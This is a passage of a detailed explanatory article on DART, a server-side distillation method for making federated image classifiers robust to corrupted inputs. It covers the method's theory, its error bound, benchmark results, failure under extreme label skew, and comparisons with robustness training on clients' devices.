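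This procedure uses no client data, which is an advantage over the experiments of Lin and colleagues, whose server held back a tenth of the original CIFAR-10 training images to decide when to stop. However, DART's server never measures the student's accuracy on the clients' task. A lower loss on public images suggests a more stable model but doesn't guarantee a more accurate one. The pseudocode also always accepts the student from the first pass, because it doesn't compute the teacher's loss for comparison. If retraining made the model worse from the start, the server would still send out a retrained model.

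The server could do up to about 30 times as much training as all the clients together. Over 1,000 rounds, ten clients with about 500 images each process 5 million images in total. Five DART runs at the limit of 200 passes over 50,000 public images would process 50 million, and the student has to handle each of them in three versions. Early stopping may end a run long before that limit, however. This division of work suits a data centre that serves phones, but it would suit a small hospital consortium less well if one of the hospitals had to provide the server.

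Bekdache and Shanbhag chose the loss weight and the number of chains by trying several values. They describe the method as sensitive to both and report the best results with loss weights between 8 and 10, but robust accuracy stayed between roughly 81% and 82.5% with loss weights from 4 to 14 and one, three or five chains. They compared these values on CIFAR-10-C, the test set they also use for their main results, even though Hendrycks and Dietterich had provided four extra corruptions for tuning. That may have raised the published scores slightly, but probably by no more than about one percentage point, because the results varied so little.

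Several of the supplementary experiments train for 200 rounds with only 4 or 10 clients, and in one of them the server runs DART after every round. With fewer clients, each holds more data, so the models tend to be more accurate both before and after retraining. The 81% robust accuracy from one of these experiments is therefore not directly comparable to the 77.4% that DART reaches with plain federated averaging and nearly even data across 100 clients.

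## Why can images of other things teach the model anything useful?

In Bekdache and Shanbhag's main experiments, the global model classifies each image as one of ten things: aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. The server retrains it on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other things, such as orchids, bottles and leopards. None of the ten answers is correct for a bottle, but retraining on these photographs still makes the model better at recognising ships in blurred images and cats in noisy ones.

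Neither of DART's losses needs a correct label, so the server can train the model on images of bottles. It isn't obvious why this should make the model more robust on images of cats.

### What the teacher's probabilities reveal

Shown a leopard, the teacher model might give a probability of 0.70 to cat, 0.15 to dog and 0.08 to deer. Shown a bus, it might give nearly all the probability to truck. It computes these probabilities from the same internal responses to fur, wheels and outlines that it uses for images of cats and trucks. To reproduce the teacher's probabilities on thousands of varied images, a student model has to respond to those features in much the same way.

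Hinton and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten digits. They trained a student to match a teacher, but removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test digits, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for class 3, a number the network adds to that class's score, was much too low. When they raised it by 3.5, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, though this slightly overstates its accuracy because they chose 3.5 to give the best results on the test set. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, but not how common threes are. DART's student starts with the teacher's biases, so it is less likely to have this problem.

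The closest evidence for photographs comes from *The Augmented Image Prior* (Asano and Saeed, 2021). Its student models started with random weights, so everything they learned about the ten CIFAR-10 classes came from the teacher model's outputs. The teacher's accuracy was 95.4%.

| Images used for distillation | Student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 95.26 |
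| 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | 94.58 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-100 images | 94.51 |
| Altered crops of a single photograph | 94.14 |

Using pictures of other things lowers the student's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the pictures need some content. In a test with a smaller student, accuracy was 93.3% with crops of a busy picture of animals and 69.3% with crops of random noise.

Bekdache and Shanbhag attribute the transfer to the teacher's "soft" predictions, meaning the full set of probabilities, but this is probably only part of the explanation. On a task with ten classes, the smaller student's accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 91.9% when Asano and Saeed gave it just the teacher's top class for each crop. With so few classes, the student can learn most of what it needs from the boundaries between the teacher's predicted classes. The other probabilities mattered more on a task with 100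 classes, where accuracy fell from 68.7% to 60.8% without them.

### How a correction on one image reaches another

Matching the teacher on a public image changes parameters that the network also uses for the clients' images. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse an extreme case. Their teacher learns to classify handwritten digits and has some extra, untrained outputs. A student with the same initial parameters as the teacher then learns to reproduce only those extra outputs, with only random noise as input. It still classifies digits far better than chance. Their explanation relies on a first-order approximation, which treats changes in the network's outputs as proportional to changes in its parameters.

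Suppose the student and teacher models each have two weights and score an image as w1 × f1 + w2 × f2, where f1 and f2 measure two visual features. A client's image has features (1, 2) and a public image has features (2, 1). The student's weights have drifted from the teacher's by (0.1, 0.2), so its score is too high by 0.5 on the client's image and by 0.4 on the public one. The server takes one step to reduce the squared error on the public image, with a learning rate of 0.1. This subtracts 0.1 × 0.4 × (2, 1) = (0.08, 0.04) from the student's weights. The remaining drift is (0.02, 0.16), so the error on the client's image, which the server does not have, falls from 0.5 to 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.34.

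In this example the drift is a multiple of the client image's features, as it would be if the two models differed by one training step on that image. The correction is then proportional to the square of the overlap between the two images' features, which here is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1)² = 16. A square is never negative, so the step cannot move the student in the wrong direction. If the public image had features (2, −1), the overlap would be zero and the step would not correct the drift.

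Li and colleagues prove their guarantee for this kind of drift, but the drift in DART is slightly different. It comes from the consistency loss on public images, and a single distillation step may increase the error on a given client image. With a drift of (0.2, −0.1), for example, the student is exactly right on the client's image before the step and wrong by 0.12 after it. Variety in the public images protects against this. In the two-weight model, if the student matches the teacher on two public images, and the features of one are not a multiple of the other's, then it has the teacher's weights and matches the teacher on every image. This is an intuition rather than a proof for a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters and non-linear layers.

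### Why consistency needs no label

A slightly rotated bottle is still a bottle, and the server can use this fact even though the model has no class for bottles. If a small rotation changes the student's probabilities for the bottle image, some of the student's internal features are too sensitive to rotation, and the consistency loss makes them less sensitive. The network uses many of the same edge and texture features for every picture, so its predictions for ships and cats should become steadier too.

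Public images help only if the model's stability carries over from them to the clients' images, and from AugMix's mild alterations to noise, blur and fog.

### What happens without one of the losses

Bekdache and Shanbhag removed one loss at a time from DART, using a ResNet-18, to measure what each loss contributes. The last column shows the difference between the two accuracies. Averaged over the corruptions, the share of test images on which corruption changed the model's answer is at least this large.

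| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training only | 93.58 | 75.09 | 18.5 |
| DART without the consistency loss | 93.46 | 75.36 | 18.1 |
| DART without the distillation loss | 19.24 | 17.53 | 1.7 |
| DART with both losses | 92.08 | 80.79 | 11.3 |

Without the consistency loss, retraining has almost no effect, which is expected because the student starts as a copy of its teacher. The tiny changes in the table may come from the network's normalisation layers, which behave slightly differently during training because they rescale signals using averages over the current batch of images.

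Without the distillation loss, the model's accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing. This is the collapse from the worked example, in which a constant prediction had zero consistency loss. Consistent with this, corruption lowers the model's accuracy by only 1.7 points, because its predictions hardly depend on the image any more. Early stopping would not detect the collapse, because the loss it monitors keeps improving as the model collapses.

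With both losses, robust accuracy rises by 5.7 points and clean accuracy falls by 1.5 points. The table doesn't include variation between runs, but in the main experiments with nearly even data, robust accuracy varied by less than one point either way for both plain federated averaging and DART, so a gain of 5.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Ensemble distillation, the source of the idea

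Distilling a federated model on unrelated images goes back to FedDF, a method by Lin and colleagues that uses all the clients' models from a round as the teacher. They used CIFAR-10 on the clients and CIFAR-100 on the server. With a Dirichlet parameter of 1, a small ResNet trained for 100 rounds with 20 clients reached 80.7% clean accuracy with FedDF and 76.0% with federated averaging. With a parameter of 0.1, the figures were 71.4% and 62.2%.

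FedDF's student also starts from the average of the clients' models. When Lin and colleagues started it from the previous round's final model instead, accuracy at a Dirichlet parameter of 1 fell from 80.4% to 74.1%. Distillation helped even on very skewed data when the server used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step, but with plain gradient steps on the same data it reduced accuracy from 62.4%, the result of averaging alone, to 57.3%.

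Lin and colleagues then varied the public images. Several collections of real photographs worked about equally well, and so did artificial pictures from an image generator that someone had trained beforehand. Random noise caused an abrupt drop. (In the experiments of Li and colleagues, noise worked better than real pictures, but their student learned from the untrained extra outputs. FedDF is closer to DART, since its student matches ordinary class probabilities.)

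Distillation can work even after classes that overlap with the clients' are removed from the public images. Lin and colleagues gave the clients CIFAR-100 and the server ImageNet, a much larger collection, and removed every ImageNet class whose name meant the same as a CIFAR-100 class or was a broader or narrower term for one. This worked even with only 1% of the images. The number of public classes made little difference in this test, though results were best when it was similar to the number in the clients' task. In another experiment, where the clients' task was ImageNet and the public images came from STL-10, which has only ten classes, the student fell about six points short of the combined teachers, whereas on CIFAR-10 the shortfall was negligible.

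Using several clients as teachers creates a problem that DART avoids by having a single teacher. A client trained only on ships may label every public image a ship, and averaging such predictions produces a poor training target. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2023), in *Selective Knowledge Sharing for Privacy-Preserving Federated Distillation without A Good Teacher*, studied systems in which clients exchange predictions instead of models. With ten clients holding one CIFAR-10 class each, existing methods reached only 10% to 16% accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 80% when each client withheld its predictions for images unlike its own data and the server dropped images whose combined prediction was uncertain.

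DART's student has to preserve the behaviour of one model, its teacher, so it does not matter whether the teacher labels a bottle "ship" or "truck". The teacher still has to be good at the clients' task. If extreme label skew has already ruined the averaged model used as the teacher, the student will perform badly too.

### A bound on the student's clean error

Bekdache and Shanbhag also give a mathematical limit on how much clean accuracy DART can lose. The idea came from a bound by Lin and colleagues, which compares a group of client models with one model trained on all the data. The DART bound compares the student with its teacher:

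student's clean error ≤ teacher's clean error + θ(γ) + (2/γ) × √(δ/2) + d/2.

The clean error is 100% minus the clean accuracy. The other terms are as follows:

- The margin of an image is the teacher's highest probability minus its second highest. The symbol γ is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the reader may choose freely, and θ(γ) is the share of public images whose margin is at most γ.
- δ is the average KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities on public images. It is the distillation loss, averaged over all images of that kind.
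- d measures how different the public images are from the clients' images. To define it, take two classifiers of the given type and compare how often they disagree on each kind of image. The distance d is twice the largest difference that any such pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2.

The proof has four steps.

1. If the student is wrong about a client's image, either the teacher is wrong too or the two disagree. The student's error is therefore at most the teacher's error plus the share of client images on which they disagree.
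2. By the definition of d, the share of disagreements on client images is at most the share on public images plus d/2.
3. The student can only disagree with the teacher if its probabilities have moved far enough. Suppose the teacher gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a margin of 0.5. For the second class to catch up, the probabilities must change by at least 0.5 in total, for instance to (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). So each disagreement involves either an image with a margin of at most γ, which accounts for θ(γ), or a total change of at least γ.
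4. The share of images with a total change of at least γ cannot exceed the average change divided by γ (Markov's inequality). Pinsker's inequality limits the total change on an image to 2 × √(KL/2). Averaging over images and applying Jensen's inequality gives (2/γ) × √(δ/2).

### Putting numbers into the bound

If the threshold is 0.5 and the average KL divergence is 0.02, the distillation term is (2/0.5) × √0.01 = 0.4. The teacher's error was 9.7% in the main experiments with nearly even data, so the bound on the student's error would be almost 50% even if the other two terms were zero. The measured error after DART was 10.8%.

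The square root makes the term slow to shrink. To bring it down from 0.4 to 0.05, the server would need a divergence of about 0.0003, some 64 times smaller. The table shows the term for several combinations:

| Average KL divergence | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A higher threshold reduces the distillation term but raises θ(γ), because more images have a margin below the threshold. This trade-off is a particular problem for DART because the public images show things outside the clients' classes, so the teacher may be unsure about many of them. Bekdache and Shanbhag suggest using only public images with a high margin. That would lower θ(γ), but the remaining images could be further from the clients' data.

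An operator can get a tighter result by stopping after the second step of the proof. The server has both the teacher and the student, so it can run them on held-out public images and count how often their top classes differ. If they differ on 4%, then 0.04, plus a small allowance for sampling error, replaces both θ(γ) and the distillation term. The clients can measure the teacher's error on their own labelled images, which leaves only d unknown.

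### The limits of the bound

The distance d is the hardest part to control because it depends on the worst pair of classifiers the network could represent, not on the actual teacher and student. For example, two classifiers could always differ on pictures of the clients' ten classes and agree on everything else. A network that is good at telling CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 pictures could come close to representing such a pair. Then d would be near 2, d/2 would be near 1, and the bound would allow an error of 100%. The bound does not account for the student's starting point or the low learning rate, which help keep the actual loss of accuracy small.

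The bound also covers only clean error and does not include the consistency loss, so it does not show that DART improves robustness. A similar argument for robustness could start from the fact that a model that is wrong on a corrupted image either was wrong on the clean one or changed its prediction. The consistency loss reduces such changes for public images under AugMix. A proof would still have to show that this reduction carries over from public images to client images and from AugMix to real corruptions, so for now the evidence for robustness comes from experiments.

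The server also cannot compute d, because that requires the clients' images. The clients could estimate something similar if the server sent them the public images. In Shao and colleagues' system, each client estimates how likely a public image is under its own data compared with other data. But downloading and scoring thousands of public images would give the clients extra work, which DART otherwise avoids. The server could not simply use the model's confidence instead, because on two of Shao and colleagues' three image benchmarks, confidence was only slightly better than chance at identifying wrong predictions.

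## How much robustness is gained, and when does the method fail?

When clients hold reasonably similar mixes of classes, DART raises accuracy on corrupted images by about four percentage points and lowers it on clean images by about two. It usually makes the model worse on both kinds of image when most clients hold only one or two classes.

### Results with four federated algorithms

Bekdache and Shanbhag gave the clients CIFAR-10 and the server CIFAR-100, and added DART to four algorithms:

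- FedAvg is plain federated averaging.
- FedProx penalises a client's copy for moving far from the global model during local training.
- FedDyn adjusts each client's loss from round to round, so that the clients' separate goals agree better with the shared one.
- FedNova corrects the average for clients that took different numbers of training steps.

The table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10-C without and with DART. The number in brackets is the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

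| Algorithm | Dirichlet parameter 100 | Dirichlet parameter 10 | Dirichlet parameter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.5 → 77.4 (−1.1) | 69.6 → 75.8 (−1.2) | 65.6 → 68.4 (−4.6) |
| FedProx | 72.7 → 79.0 (−1.2) | 71.9 → 77.2 (−1.9) | 70.2 → 73.9 (−1.8) |
| FedDyn | 67.7 → 71.2 (−1.8) | 66.7 → 69.5 (−1.2) | 64.3 → 67.2 (−1.6) |
| FedNova | 69.5 → 72.6 (−1.4) | 67.9 → 71.8 (−1.0) | 64.9 → 67.6 (−2.4) |

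For Dirichlet parameters of 100, 10 and 1, robust accuracy rises in all twelve comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, while clean accuracy falls by 1.8 points on average. These are the paper's headline figures. When the results at 0.1 are included, the average gain in robust accuracy shrinks to 2.1 points and the average loss of clean accuracy grows to 2.8 points.

DART's largest gain is 6.9 points, for FedAvg on nearly even data. It cuts the error rate on corrupted images from 29.5% to 22.6%, removing a little under a quarter of the errors.

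DART loses accuracy on clean images and gains it on corrupted ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if the share of corrupted images in use exceeds loss / (loss + gain). For FedAvg on nearly even data, this threshold is 1.1 / (1.1 + 6.9), or about 14%. At a Dirichlet parameter of 1, it rises to 4.6 / (4.6 + 2.8), or about 62%, and few cameras produce that many corrupted images. FedProx is a better choice there, with a threshold of 33%.

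### The failure under extreme label skew

At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, robust accuracy falls for three of the four algorithms. The figures come from the supplement by Bekdache and Shanbhag:

| Algorithm | Clean accuracy without DART (%) | Clean accuracy with DART (%) | Robust accuracy without DART (%) | Robust accuracy with DART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 49.0 ± 14.6 | 43.0 ± 15.8 | 37.1 ± 10.7 | 32.9 ± 14.7 |
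| FedProx | 68.0 ± 1.3 | 66.9 ± 4.3 | 56.7 ± 0.8 | 58.7 ± 2.1 |
| FedDyn | 34.7 ± 7.5 | 23.8 ± 15.3 | 31.6 ± 6.4 | 21.9 ± 13.6 |
| FedNova | 54.3 ± 3.8 | 48.0 ± 6.0 | 45.0 ± 3.1 | 40.5 ± 5.1 |

The spreads between runs are large. If each is a standard deviation over, say, five runs, then FedAvg's fall of 4.2 points has a standard error of about 8 points and could easily be due to chance. FedProx's rise of 2.0 points would be about twice its standard error, which is also weak evidence. With DART, FedProx's spread is exactly 0.0 for contrast and for glass blur but 4.3 for clean images, which would be surprising if all these numbers came from the same set of several runs. Still, clean accuracy falls for all four algorithms, so DART probably does harm here, though how much is uncertain.

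Judging from the figures, the likely cause is a weak teacher, though Bekdache and Shanbhag did not test this. FedProx produces the most accurate teacher and is the only algorithm that gains, while FedDyn produces the least accurate one and loses the most. The gap between clean and robust accuracy narrows for all four algorithms, for example from 11.9 to 10.1 points for FedAvg. So the consistency loss still seems to make predictions steadier, but the distillation loss fails to preserve accuracy as it should.

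A teacher that gives similar probabilities for every image would explain this. Suppose it gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for one public image and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for another. A student that ignores the image and always answers with the average, (0.55, 0.25, 0.2), has a distillation loss of only about 0.007. If the teacher instead gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), always answering with the average gives a loss of 0.46, over 60 times as much. Distillation therefore does little to stop the student from ignoring the image when the teacher hardly distinguishes between images.

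Extreme skew could easily produce such a teacher. If every client held a single class, ten clients drawn at random from 100 would have a one-in-three chance of missing any given class, so a typical round would miss about three of the ten classes. The average would then depend heavily on which clients took part just before the server ran DART. Freire and colleagues describe the same instability in their review of federated distillation. On skewed data, they report, the global model may oscillate, converge slowly or stop improving well below the accuracy of ordinary training.

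An operator with very skewed data should therefore change the federated algorithm before considering DART. Switching from FedAvg to FedProx raises robust accuracy from 37.1% to 56.7% without retraining on the server. However, FedProx increases the clients' training time and memory use. Bekdache and Shanbhag measured increases of 6% and 30% respectively on a small NVIDIA computer, but *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2022) reports an 81% increase in time per round on a data-centre chip, from 6.7 minutes with FedAvg to 12.1 with FedProx.

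DART starts to do harm somewhere between Dirichlet parameters of 1 and 0.1, but Bekdache and Shanbhag tested no value in between. For FedAvg, the harm may start near 1, where the gain is 2.8 points but robust accuracy with DART varies by 5.5 points either way between runs.

### Which corruptions improve

The average gain hides large differences between corruptions. The table shows the changes for FedAvg on nearly even data:

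| Group | Change in accuracy with DART (points) | Group average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian +16.2, impulse +13.6, shot +13.4, speckle +13.2 | 55.6 → 69.7 |
| Blur | Gaussian +15.0, glass +11.7, zoom +10.9, defocus +9.0, motion +8.3 | 66.6 → 77.5 |
| Weather | spatter +3.2, frost +3.0, snow +2.0, fog 0.0, brightness −1.5 | 79.7 → 81.0 |
| Digital | contrast +5.6, pixelation +4.6, elastic +2.0, JPEG +1.5, saturation −0.9 | 77.1 → 79.6 |

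Noise and blur account for nine of the 19 corruptions but about 85% of the total gain. An operator can expect a large improvement from DART for cameras used at night, but none for cameras used in fog.

Bekdache and Shanbhag attribute the results for brightness and saturation to these corruptions being mild. The untreated model was already within about three points of its clean accuracy on both, so it had little to regain, and the small general loss of accuracy outweighed any benefit. This does not explain the result for fog, which lowered the untreated model's accuracy by almost eight points. AugMix's alterations may resemble blur more than fog, since overlaying shifted copies of a picture blurs it.

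The effect on accuracy under weather corruptions also depends on the algorithm. With FedNova, average accuracy on the five weather corruptions falls by about half a point, and with FedDyn it hardly changes. On noise, FedNova gains 4.5 points and FedDyn gains 6.1, compared with 14.1 for FedAvg.

The model remains fragile even where DART helps most. After DART, FedAvg's accuracy is 64.0% under Gaussian noise and 57.7% under glass blur, compared with 89.2% on clean images.

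### Unfamiliar corruptions and stability

The gains are smaller on CIFAR-10-C-bar, whose corruptions differ more from AugMix's alterations. On nearly even data, accuracy rises from 69.0% to 72.8% for FedAvg, from 71.1% to 74.0% for FedProx, from 65.2% to 66.8% for FedDyn and from 67.8% to 68.9% for FedNova.

Over the twelve comparisons with Dirichlet parameters of 100, 10 and 1, the average gain is 1.7 points, so about 40% of the 4.2-point gain on CIFAR-10-C carries over. About 70% carried over in the experiments of Mintun and colleagues, who used AugMix in ordinary training with labels. When data is split nearly evenly among clients, an operator who doesn't know what kinds of damage to expect should plan for a gain of one to four points rather than three to seven.

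It takes less label skew to reduce this smaller gain. At a Dirichlet parameter of 1, the average improvement on C-bar is only 0.6 points, and FedAvg loses half a point. At 0.1, FedAvg, FedDyn and FedNova lose between 4.8 and 9.7 points, while FedProx gains 0.3.

On CIFAR-10-P, DART lowers the flip probability by 0.4 points on average and by at most 0.8. For FedAvg on nearly even data, it falls from 4.9% to 4.1%, so the prediction changes about once every 24 frames instead of once every 20. FedAvg's predictions also become steadier at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, where the flip probability falls from 6.0% to 5.3%, but they become less accurate.

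### Other networks and other client data

The main experiments all use ResNet-18. Bekdache and Shanbhag also tried MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones, and VGG-16, an older and simpler design. Ten clients trained each network with FedAvg for about 1,000 seconds, which allowed 83 rounds for ResNet-18, 141 for MobileNet and 135 for VGG-16. The time limit does not include the server's work.

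| Network | Clean accuracy without → with DART (%) | Robust accuracy without → with DART (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.0 → 87.6 | 71.3 → 75.9 |
| MobileNet | 89.8 → 88.1 | 72.4 → 75.7 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 → 88.8 | 72.1 → 77.1 |

The average gain of 4.3 points and the average loss of 1.7 are close to those in the main experiments, so the method does not depend on one particular network. But all three networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and the results include no measure of spread.

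Running DART more often helps a little. In a test with four clients and 200 rounds, one run at the end gave ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 81.98%, and eight runs spread over training gave 83.39%. MobileNet and VGG-16 gained one point or less from the extra runs. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the last run, so an operator with little server time could skip the others.

In another experiment, Bekdache and Shanbhag swapped the two datasets. Ten clients held CIFAR-100 and the server held CIFAR-10, so the public images covered far fewer kinds of object than the clients' task. DART again had higher robust accuracy than plain FedAvg and lower clean accuracy. It also did better than having the clients use AugMix themselves, until each client had trained for about 2,500 seconds or used about 30 kilojoules. The supplement shows these results only as curves, so the size of the gain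 is hard to compare with the other experiments.

### How far this is from the best ordinary training

Researchers who can collect all the labelled images in one place reach much higher scores. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, set a record of 93.54% on the main 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. They added a million artificial images to the training data and repainted some of the pictures in the styles of paintings. The table compares their results with the federated ones on nearly even data, using the same 15 corruptions:

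| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C, 15 corruptions (%) | C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.3 | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| FedAvg with DART | 89.2 | 76.3 | 72.8 |
| FedProx with DART | 90.2 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| Central, standard | 94.6 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Central, AugMix | 95.8 | 86.6 | 82.5 |
| Central, best | 97.0 | 93.5 | 88.4 |

Standard central training scores only two points higher than FedAvg on corrupted images, so federated training is not the main reason for the fragility. The gains from training on altered images differ more. AugMix adds 15 points in central training, where the images are labelled and show the classes the model is learning, while DART adds 6.7 points using similar alterations on unlabelled images of other things.

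Siedel and colleagues used a 28-layer network instead of the 18-layer ResNet-18, but the extra depth explains little of the difference. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' public ranking of robust models, *RobustBench*, lists two centrally trained ResNet-18 models that score 89.1% and 89.6% on the same corruptions. These scores show what a ResNet-18 can achieve, but a server without the clients' data might not match them. Training for robustness on the clients recovers more of the difference, but takes more of their time and energy.

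Stronger alterations might improve DART. The server could repaint public images in the same way, since repainting needs no labels. However, the benefits may not be additive. When Siedel and colleagues combined their method with AugMix's consistency loss, robust accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and fell by 2.9 points on the equivalent test for Tiny ImageNet.

### What nobody has tested yet

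All of DART's published results come from pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, while one slice of a CT scan has 256 times as many pixels. AugMix itself works on larger pictures. Croce and colleagues list a ResNet-50's accuracy on the corrupted version of ImageNet as 39.5% after standard training and 49.3% after training with AugMix. But that network trained on labelled images of the classes it was tested on, so the result is weak evidence of how well robustness transfers from unrelated public pictures at that size.

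The corruptions are also artificial. CIFAR-10-C applies one filter at a time, whereas a real camera at night may produce noise, motion blur and compression artefacts in the same picture. The simulated clients differ in their mix of classes but not in their equipment, although hospitals often have different scanners. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues tested FedAgain on real medical images, but they studied clients with corrupted training data.

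Bekdache and Shanbhag leave transformers to future work. Most current language models and many image models are transformers, but they may have less to gain from the method. The best model that Croce and colleagues list for corrupted ImageNet is a transformer with 67.6% accuracy, far above either ResNet-50.

Rotation and shearing make no sense for text, sound or financial records, so someone would first have to design suitable alterations. The nearest evidence comes from Xiao and Liu (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Federated Distillation with Domain-Aware Proxy*. They trained transformers to judge whether product reviews were positive. Five clients each held reviews from one category, such as baby products or clothing, and shared predictions on public reviews with the server instead of sending their models. The test used reviews from categories that no client had.

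The global model's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 80.7 when the public reviews came from the clients' own categories and 81.4 when they came from other categories. It rose to 82.9 when the clients and the server also selected the most relevant reviews in each round. But on clothing, one of the clients' own categories, the score fell from 91.4 to 81.9. Public data can therefore improve performance on unfamiliar text while again reducing it on familiar text. However, the experiment tested a change of topic, not damaged inputs such as misspelt or garbled reviews.

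The experiments used at most 100 clients, so they don't show how the method performs in cross-device systems, which Freire and colleagues put at 1,000 to 10 billion devices. Using more clients per round might make extreme skew less harmful. With 50 single-class clients per round instead of ten, the chance that a given class is missing falls from about a third to about half a per cent. But each client's copy would still be biased towards its own class, so the teacher could remain weak.

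No one appears to have independently replicated DART as of early December 2026. Replication is generally difficult in this field, since only 22% of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed released their code. Raj and colleagues note that results are also hard to compare because papers on robust federated learning use different datasets, measures and ways of dividing the data.

The closest related work on images is *TrajSyn* (2025), which also moves robust training to the server to spare the clients that work. The server builds artificial training images from the clients' successive updates and uses them to defend the model against adversarial examples. *TrajSyn* reports consistent gains against these attacks, which supports doing robust training on the server but doesn't show how well DART handles noise and blur outside the original experiments.

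## Would it be better to train for robustness on the clients' devices?

Training for robustness on the clients' devices is usually better if they have enough time and memory. With data spread nearly evenly across clients and 1,000 full rounds, clients that train with AugMix produce a model with 82.5% robust accuracy, compared with 77.4% for plain federated averaging with DART. But every client needs about 2.6 times as much time and memory to train with AugMix, so DART is the better choice when clients lack either.

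### Training with AugMix on the clients

A client has labels for its images, which the server lacks. It can alter its own images with AugMix and minimise

client's loss = −ln(probability of the correct class) + loss weight × consistency loss.

In the worked example for DART, the model gave the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original image, and the consistency loss was 0.056. With a loss weight of 12, the client's loss is 0.36 + 0.67 = 1.03 if the first class is correct and 1.61 + 0.67 = 2.28 if the second class is correct. In the second case, training moves the model towards the right answer. DART's loss would be the same in both cases.

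The weight of 12 comes from *Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning under Data Corruption* (Fang, Ye and Yang, 2023). Its system, AugHFL, is for clients that use different networks, so a server cannot average their parameters. Four clients, each with 10,000 images, share their predictions on 5,000 public CIFAR-100 images, and each learns to match the others' predictions. Each client also gets a reliability score, which is higher if its predictions change less when the public images are corrupted. The score is meant to make clients learn more from reliable partners. But the published formula multiplies each client's learning step by its own score, so a reliable client would learn more from the others rather than teach them more.

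The table shows average accuracy over the four clients when their training images were clean:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 78.0 | 63.4 |
| With shared predictions | 78.6 | 63.5 |
| With reliability scores as well | 78.8 | 64.9 |
| With AugMix images as well | 72.1 | 59.8 |
| With the consistency loss as well (AugHFL) | 77.9 | 71.2 |

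Nearly all the benefit comes from combining AugMix with the consistency loss. Training on the altered images without this loss made the models worse, although it had helped in the centralized training experiments in *AugMix*.

AugHFL also helps when the clients' training images are corrupted. When all the training images were corrupted, clients training alone reached 58.1% accuracy on corrupted test images, and clients using AugHFL reached 70.0%. This is an easier test than DART's, because the training and test images had the same 15 types of corruption.

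*Robust Asymmetric Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Corrupted Clients* (Fang, Ye and Du, 2025) introduces RAHFL, a successor to AugHFL designed for the same setting. A client now learns only from clients whose models are at least as accurate as its own. It also trains its network to produce similar internal features for images of the same class. Accuracy on corrupted images rose to 77.4% with clean training data and 77.6% with fully corrupted data. These figures may be slightly too high, because the clients use part of a general test set to decide whom to learn from. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that RAHFL adds computation and needs a public dataset. DART also needs public data, but it spares clients the extra computation.

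Bekdache and Shanbhag compare DART with a simpler method, FedAugMix, in which all clients train the same network with AugMix and the server combines the copies as usual. Their results are therefore weak evidence about AugHFL or RAHFL as complete systems. They also adapt two methods from central training, PRIME and AFA, into federated versions called FedPrime and FedAFA. PRIME applies random filters, distortions and colour changes to images. AFA adds wave-like patterns and uses separate normalisation layers for the altered images.

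### The cost on a small device

Bekdache and Shanbhag measured the cost of one training step on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory. They ran the accuracy experiments on data-centre chips and used the Jetson measurements to estimate how long clients would take. The table gives costs relative to FedAvg, for a ResNet-18 and batches of 64 small images:

| Method | Calculations | Memory | Time | Energy | Seconds per batch |
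|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| FedAFA | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.75 |
| FedAugMix | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.02 |
| FedPrime | 3.0 | 2.6 | 21.5 | 5.7 | 8.28 |

FedAugMix runs the network on three versions of each image, which explains the threefold increase in calculations. FedPrime needs as many calculations in the network as FedAugMix but takes eight times as long, and it draws only about 1 watt on average, compared with about 4 watts for FedAugMix. The graphics processor is probably idle most of the time while images are being altered, so faster image-processing code might remove much of the extra time. The upper end of the range, 21.5 times the training time, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long robust training has to take.

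In absolute terms, training in the main experiments takes modest amounts of time and energy. A client with 500 images that takes part in 100 rounds trains for about 5 minutes in total with FedAvg, 13 minutes with FedAugMix and 1.8 hours with FedPrime. FedAugMix uses about 3.2 kilojoules in total, roughly 6% of the charge in a 15-watt-hour phone battery, which most devices could handle. But images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, have 49 times as many pixels as those in the experiments. If training time grew in proportion, the totals would be about 4 hours for FedAvg and 11 hours for FedAugMix.

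### Why fewer rounds do not save memory

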